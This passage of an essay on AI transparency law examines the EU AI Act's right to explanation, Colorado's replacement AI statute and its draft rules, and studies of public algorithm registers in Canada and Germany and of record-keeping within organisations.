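In *Reclaiming transparency*, Busuioc, Curtin and Almada (2022) worry that a company that explains itself also chooses what to say. They distinguish a logic of disclosure, under which outsiders can see original documents and data, from a logic of communication, under which the people who hold the information describe it but keep the information itself hidden. They argue that the European Commission's proposal for the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, moved from disclosure to communication, with no external check on whether the descriptions were accurate, and that its confidentiality rules would entrench secrecy. Once a company has supplied an explanation, a request to see the underlying material can look unnecessary.

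They illustrate the stakes with the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which tax authorities used an algorithm that disproportionately flagged people with a migration background. Many wrongly accused families went bankrupt. When some tried to challenge the system, they were told that officials could not access the algorithm's inputs.

CK's case makes the concern about accuracy seem well founded, since the information she received contradicted the assessment that had counted against her. The CJEU's procedure partly meets the objection, because a regulator or court can compare an explanation with the material behind it. But this comparison is private, and Busuioc and colleagues see disclosure to a small group bound by confidentiality as part of the problem. They accept that most people find raw documents harder to use, but argue that lawyers, academics and NGOs can interpret the documents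 for them.

Explanations may still be useful despite this criticism. CK could hardly have used the formula without help, but she might have learned what to dispute from an explanation in plain language. The criticism does show that someone independent needs to verify an explanation. The EU adopted a revised AI Act in 2024, and the final text still requires authorities to protect trade secrets and source code.

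### The AI Act's right to an explanation

Article 86 of the final Act also creates a right to an explanation, which the Commission had not proposed. Kaminski and Malgieri (2026) devote a chapter to it in *The Right to Explanation in the AI Act*. The right covers decisions that an organisation bases on output from most of the high-risk systems in the Act's Annex III, which include systems for recruitment, education, migration and credit scoring. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person affected considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. That person can then ask the "deployer", the organisation using the system, for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision.

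Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, Article 86 of the AI Act isn't limited to decisions that software makes alone. If a recruiter reads a program's ranking and then rejects a candidate, the candidate may have a right to know what part the ranking played. *Déjà vu?* (2025), a comparison of the two articles, concludes that the AI Act gives people complementary protection. Article 86 applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right, so Radtke, in *Right to explanation*, asks what the GDPR leaves for Article 86 to cover after *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. The most obvious answer is the many decisions in which a human plays a real part.

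BEUC's *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) calls the right essential for accountability, enforcement and redress. In MediaLaws' *The AI Act's Right to Explanation*, however, the legal scholar Simona Demkova objects that the duty to explain falls only on the deployer, while the company or agency that built the system often has the information that matters. Her example is ETIAS, the EU's system for authorising travel. An immigration officer might say that a search in ETIAS led to a refusal and that someone checked the result manually. Demkova thinks this would probably satisfy Article 86, but the traveller still wouldn't know whether the system had relied on discriminatory profiling, and the officer might not know either.

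Demkova proposes that courts read Article 86 together with the duty of public authorities to give reasons for their decisions. Officers would then have to consult Frontex, the EU border agency, which she identifies as the provider of the ETIAS algorithm. This is a plausible solution for public bodies, but the duty to give reasons does not bind a bank that buys its scoring software from another company. She also proposes that deployers in general obtain enough information from developers to explain their systems, although Article 86 doesn't mention developers. Even on her reading, only the affected person receives the explanation, so the article doesn't address Kaminski's concern that the GDPR leaves out the public as an audience.

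It is also uncertain when people can start to use the right to an explanation in Article 86 of the AI Act. The Act's general application date was 2 August 2026, and a recent package of amendments left it unchanged, according to SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI*. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* reports that the amendments took effect on 27 July 2026, but they postponed the rules for Annex III systems to 2 December 2027, as Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains. Article 86 is in the Act's section on remedies, not in its chapter on high-risk systems, so on a literal reading it already applies. A company could argue that no system legally counts as high-risk until the rules that define the category take effect. If courts agree, people will have to rely on the GDPR until December 2027, and a job candidate whom a recruiter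 rejected after reading a program's ranking may have no right to an explanation until then.

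## Do disclosure rules make anyone answerable in practice?

Colorado's 2024 AI law included both parts of Kaminski's scheme: rights for individuals and duties to assess whole systems. Its replacement, due to take effect on 1 January 2027, keeps rights for individuals but removes most of the duties. The 2024 law never took effect, so nobody can compare results, but the two texts show what each audience would learn. Recent studies of public algorithm registers and of record-keeping at work provide evidence of what organisations actually disclose.

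### What Colorado dropped

Colorado's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024) covered "high-risk" AI systems that influence decisions in areas such as jobs, housing and credit. Developers and deployers had to take reasonable care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination. Deployers also had to run risk management programmes and carry out impact assessments. They had to give people the principal reasons for any adverse decision, according to the law firm Davis Polk.

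Governor Jared Polis signed the bill with reservations and, according to the National Law Review, urged lawmakers to "significantly improve" it. The legislature postponed its start from February to June 2026, the AI company xAI sued to stop it, and the US Justice Department joined the suit. On 14 May 2026, Polis signed the replacement, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), which imposes no duty of reasonable care and does not require risk management programmes or impact assessments.

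A refused applicant still has substantial rights under the new law. A deployer must tell people that software influences a decision, although a prominent public notice is enough. Within 30 days of an adverse decision, the deployer must describe the decision and the software's role in plain language, and explain how to find out which system it used and where the data came from. The applicant can correct inaccurate data, such as a car loan listed as unpaid after she has paid it off, and ask for a review by someone with the training and authority to override the result.

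These rights have large gaps. The invented lender owes her a review only "to the extent commercially reasonable", which the statute doesn't define, so it could argue that reviewing all 2,600 refusals would cost too much. It could also withhold trade secrets as long as it told her it was doing so. After *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, a European company withholding a trade secret has to show it to a regulator or court, but the Colorado statute has no such procedure. The statute also no longer requires deployers to give the principal reasons for a decision.

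The attorney general may restore that requirement in the rules he must adopt by 1 January 2027. The Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026), a draft from August, would make deployers state the principal reasons "with specificity". They could do this by naming the applicant's credit score and length of employment, but not by citing internal policies. If the decision rested on a risk score, the deployer would have to disclose the score and the data behind it. A deployer that could not accurately explain the principal reasons would be breaking the law, which would discourage companies from turning people down with a model they can't explain.

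These details may change, since the department issued a revised draft on 6 October and held a hearing on 26 October. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (Crenshaw, 2026), the US Chamber of Commerce asked for at least 12 months between the final rules and the first obligations. The department had offered only to focus enforcement on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adjust. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) and two other advocacy groups asked for stronger rules.

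Expert overseers lose more than individuals do under the new law. An impact assessment might have revealed the invented lender's higher refusal rate for group B, which no individual letter could show. The lender must now keep records for three years, but only those reasonably necessary to show that it complied, mostly by sending notices and handling requests. The software's developer must supply instructions for monitoring the system, and the August draft suggests that these cover aggregate data where appropriate. But the statute does not require the lender to calculate its refusal rates.

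Discrimination remains illegal under other laws. The new statute confirms that using software is not a defence, divides fault between developers and deployers, and voids contract terms that would shift liability for discrimination. An applicant in group B could still sue, but she would first need reason to suspect the lender, and the lender no longer has to check for a disparity.

Only the attorney general can enforce the new duties. If he thinks a company can fix a violation, he must first give it 60 days to do so, unless the violation was knowing or repeated. The Colorado General Assembly gave his department $46,190 for the 2026–27 budget year, assuming it would need 0.4 of an extra full-time employee. The law will be in force for only half of that year, but the sum is still very small for supervising employers, landlords, banks and schools across a state.

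The public will get statistics about enforcement rather than about algorithms. Each year from January 2028, the attorney general must tell legislators how many actions his office has filed and how many companies it has given time to fix violations. The requirement expires in January 2030, so it guarantees only two reports.

Applied to Colorado's new law, Kaminski's argument in *Binary Governance* suggests that the law will be better at correcting mistakes about individuals than at finding faults that affect whole groups. That prediction could be too pessimistic if the attorney general's office receives enough complaints to notice patterns.

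### The case for asking less

Supporters of the narrower law can reply that the 2024 Act protected nobody because it was "never implemented" (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026, *A view from DC*). The replacement grew out of a working group that included consumer advocates as well as businesses. It passed both houses with an overwhelming majority, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute*. A modest duty that companies comply with may do more good than an ambitious one that never takes effect, although the law firm warns that xAI's lawsuit could delay the new law too.

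Another argument against the 2024 Act is the cost of complying with it. When Polis signed it, he complained that it created a "complex compliance regime". A small employer that buys a hiring tool may not have the data or staff to assess it for discrimination. Crenshaw faults the department for publishing no estimate of what even the narrower law's rules would cost, and anyone who argues that the 2024 Act cost too much needs an estimate too.

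The systemic duties might also have achieved less than intended. According to the summary in Plural Policy's *Consumer Protections for Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a developer that complied with specified provisions of the 2024 Act would have had a rebuttable presumption that it had used reasonable care. One of these provisions required it to give deployers certain information about the system. A developer could therefore have improved its legal position by producing documents, even if it did not make its software fairer.

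Another Colorado law still requires some systemic disclosure. Davis Wright Tremaine notes that the Colorado Privacy Act requires companies that profile people for certain important decisions to disclose the logic they use and whether anyone has evaluated the system for accuracy, fairness or bias. It is unclear how these duties will fit with the new ones.

How much Colorado lost by dropping impact assessments depends partly on whether organisations would have taken them seriously. Public registers give some reason to doubt that they would have.

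### What registers reveal and omit

In November 2025, the Canadian government published its first register of AI systems across federal bodies. In *Bureaucratic Silences*, Das, Tessono and colleagues (2026) analysed all 409 entries, counting what the fields contained and coding what the descriptions revealed about data, procedures and human judgement. About 86% of the systems are for government employees rather than the public, and 21% use personal information. Outside vendors built 38% of them, and Microsoft accounts for 46 systems.

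The register contains much less about how officials use the software. A border agency program called SSAName3 draws on 28 banks of personal data to produce ranked matches and security flags, but its entry has almost nothing on how officers review them. Few entries describe staff training, and about a quarter do not specify what data the system uses. The register covers only 42 of more than 200 federal departments and agencies. Chinook, a much-criticised tool the immigration department has used to process visa applications, is missing, unless it appears under another name.

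Canada already requires federal agencies to assess the impact of automated decision systems and publish the results. Das and colleagues saw few completed assessments in the register, and cite an earlier count that found published government assessments for only 4% of 303 automated tools. Some of those tools may not have needed an assessment, but the figure still supports the suspicion that a legal duty to assess often produces no public assessment, and it is a reason to enforce that duty.

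The Canadian researchers conclude that registers like this one risk offering "visibility without contestability". They studied the text of the register, so they can show what it omits but not how readers use the information it includes. Their own article is a small counterexample, since they used the register to document the government's dependence on foreign vendors and to show that it omitted a controversial system.

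Germany has no national algorithm register, so Peljto, Heilmann and Cerrato (2026), in *Are Algorithm Registers Transparent?*, audited the two main substitutes. MaKI ("marketplace of AI opportunities") listed 115 active systems in public administration in May 2026. Plattform Lernende Systeme, which focuses on research and industry, listed 1,305 projects. The auditors turned a published proposal for a national register into checklists and marked each item as present, absent, partly present or impossible for an outsider to check.

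Both platforms reported basic facts, such as a system's purpose, reasonably well. MaKI had fields for data protection impact assessments, but they were empty for every system the auditors analysed, with no public explanation. Plattform Lernende Systeme had no such fields. Neither platform offered a clear way to comment on a particular entry.

MaKI's operators call it a transparency register, but participation is voluntary and its main function is to help agencies find and reuse one another's software. The checklist also gives a missing institutional logo the same weight as a missing assessment of fundamental rights. So although the audit is good evidence that these platforms serve the public poorly, it shows little about what a compulsory register could do.

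Neither the Canadian nor the German study measured who reads the registers. The closest evidence is a 2024 Dutch study by Nieuwenhuizen, which Peljto and colleagues summarise. Oversight authorities and civil society watchdogs told her that the information was of limited use, and only 5% of entries included a fundamental rights assessment. The civil servants who wrote the entries may have benefited most, because registering a system made them consider whether it was justified, what its legal basis was and how to manage its risks.

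### What record-keeping does to an organisation

Something similar may happen inside companies. In *Accountability Capture*, Chappidi, Cobbe and colleagues (2025) surveyed 100 people in 21 countries who build, manage or use algorithmic systems. They argue that keeping records for accountability leads people to organise their work around what the records will show. The title adapts an idea from Philip Agre, who in the 1990s described how organisations rearrange work so that computers can track it. It does not refer to the capture of a regulator by an industry.

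Of the 100 respondents, 58 agreed that record-keeping had changed their organisation, and 50 of them called the change positive. When respondents described the changes in their own words, seven mentioned better compliance, five employee wellbeing, four efficiency and only one fairness. But in 23 of the 100 answers, respondents reported that employees had tried to resist or evade record-keeping. One respondent described people who altered data in bulk to meet performance targets and changed it back after the audit.

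The researchers recruited their sample through an online platform, most respondents had no more than five years' experience, and they were judging their own employers. The most common purpose of the records was internal, as 74% of respondents said their organisation used them to monitor or improve the system's performance. The survey therefore provides little evidence about what a legal duty would achieve. The altered data is still a more serious warning than the empty fields in Germany, because a better form won't stop people falsifying what they enter. An auditor might catch them by comparing the records with system logs that employees can't edit.

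### Poor design or a missing audience?

Most of this evidence concerns weak forms of disclosure. Agencies could stay out of the German platforms, and those that joined could leave important fields blank. Peljto and colleagues cite a 2024 comparison of five jurisdictions which found that no country had legally enforceable, comprehensive disclosure standards for AI in the public sector. To show that disclosure cannot work, researchers would need to find that organisations behaved no better even with a complete register, enforced assessments and capable readers. None of these studies covered such a register.

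Making the fields compulsory would still not create what Kemper and Kolkman call a critical audience, people who can interpret the information and act on it. Complete entries about SSAName3 would change little if nobody outside the border agency could judge whether its checks were adequate. In the record-keeping survey, only 11% of respondents said that other organisations had queried or challenged their records, which may mean that outside scrutiny is rare. Wider access might help if the reason is that few outsiders can see the records, but publishing more would achieve little if few are interested.

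Waiting for a critical audience before disclosing anything also risks circularity, because watchdogs can't develop expertise in systems they don't know exist. The Canadian researchers could analyse the federal register only because the government had published it. It seems better to ask how a law could help such an audience form.

One answer is to involve affected groups, as Kaminski and Malgieri describe in *Impacted Stakeholder Participation in AI and Data Governance*. In the lender's case, a borrowers' association might receive the refusal rates, hire a statistician and question the 43% debt limit before the lender adopts it. Unlike a casual visitor to a register, the association would have a strong reason to read the figures. If the law also required the lender to respond, the association could insist on a reply instead of only complaining.

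Participation requires someone to pay the statistician and decide who speaks for the applicants in group B. A lender that chooses its own critics will probably choose mild ones. If the group cannot demand documents or a reply, consultation may become as empty as the assessment fields in MaKI.

Colorado's rulemaking is a limited example of such participation. The statute requires the attorney general to involve consumer advocates as well as developers and deployers, and to hold at least one public hearing. A lawyer from EPIC testified at a hearing. But once the rules are final and a bank or employer starts using a system, the statute gives affected groups no role in overseeing it.
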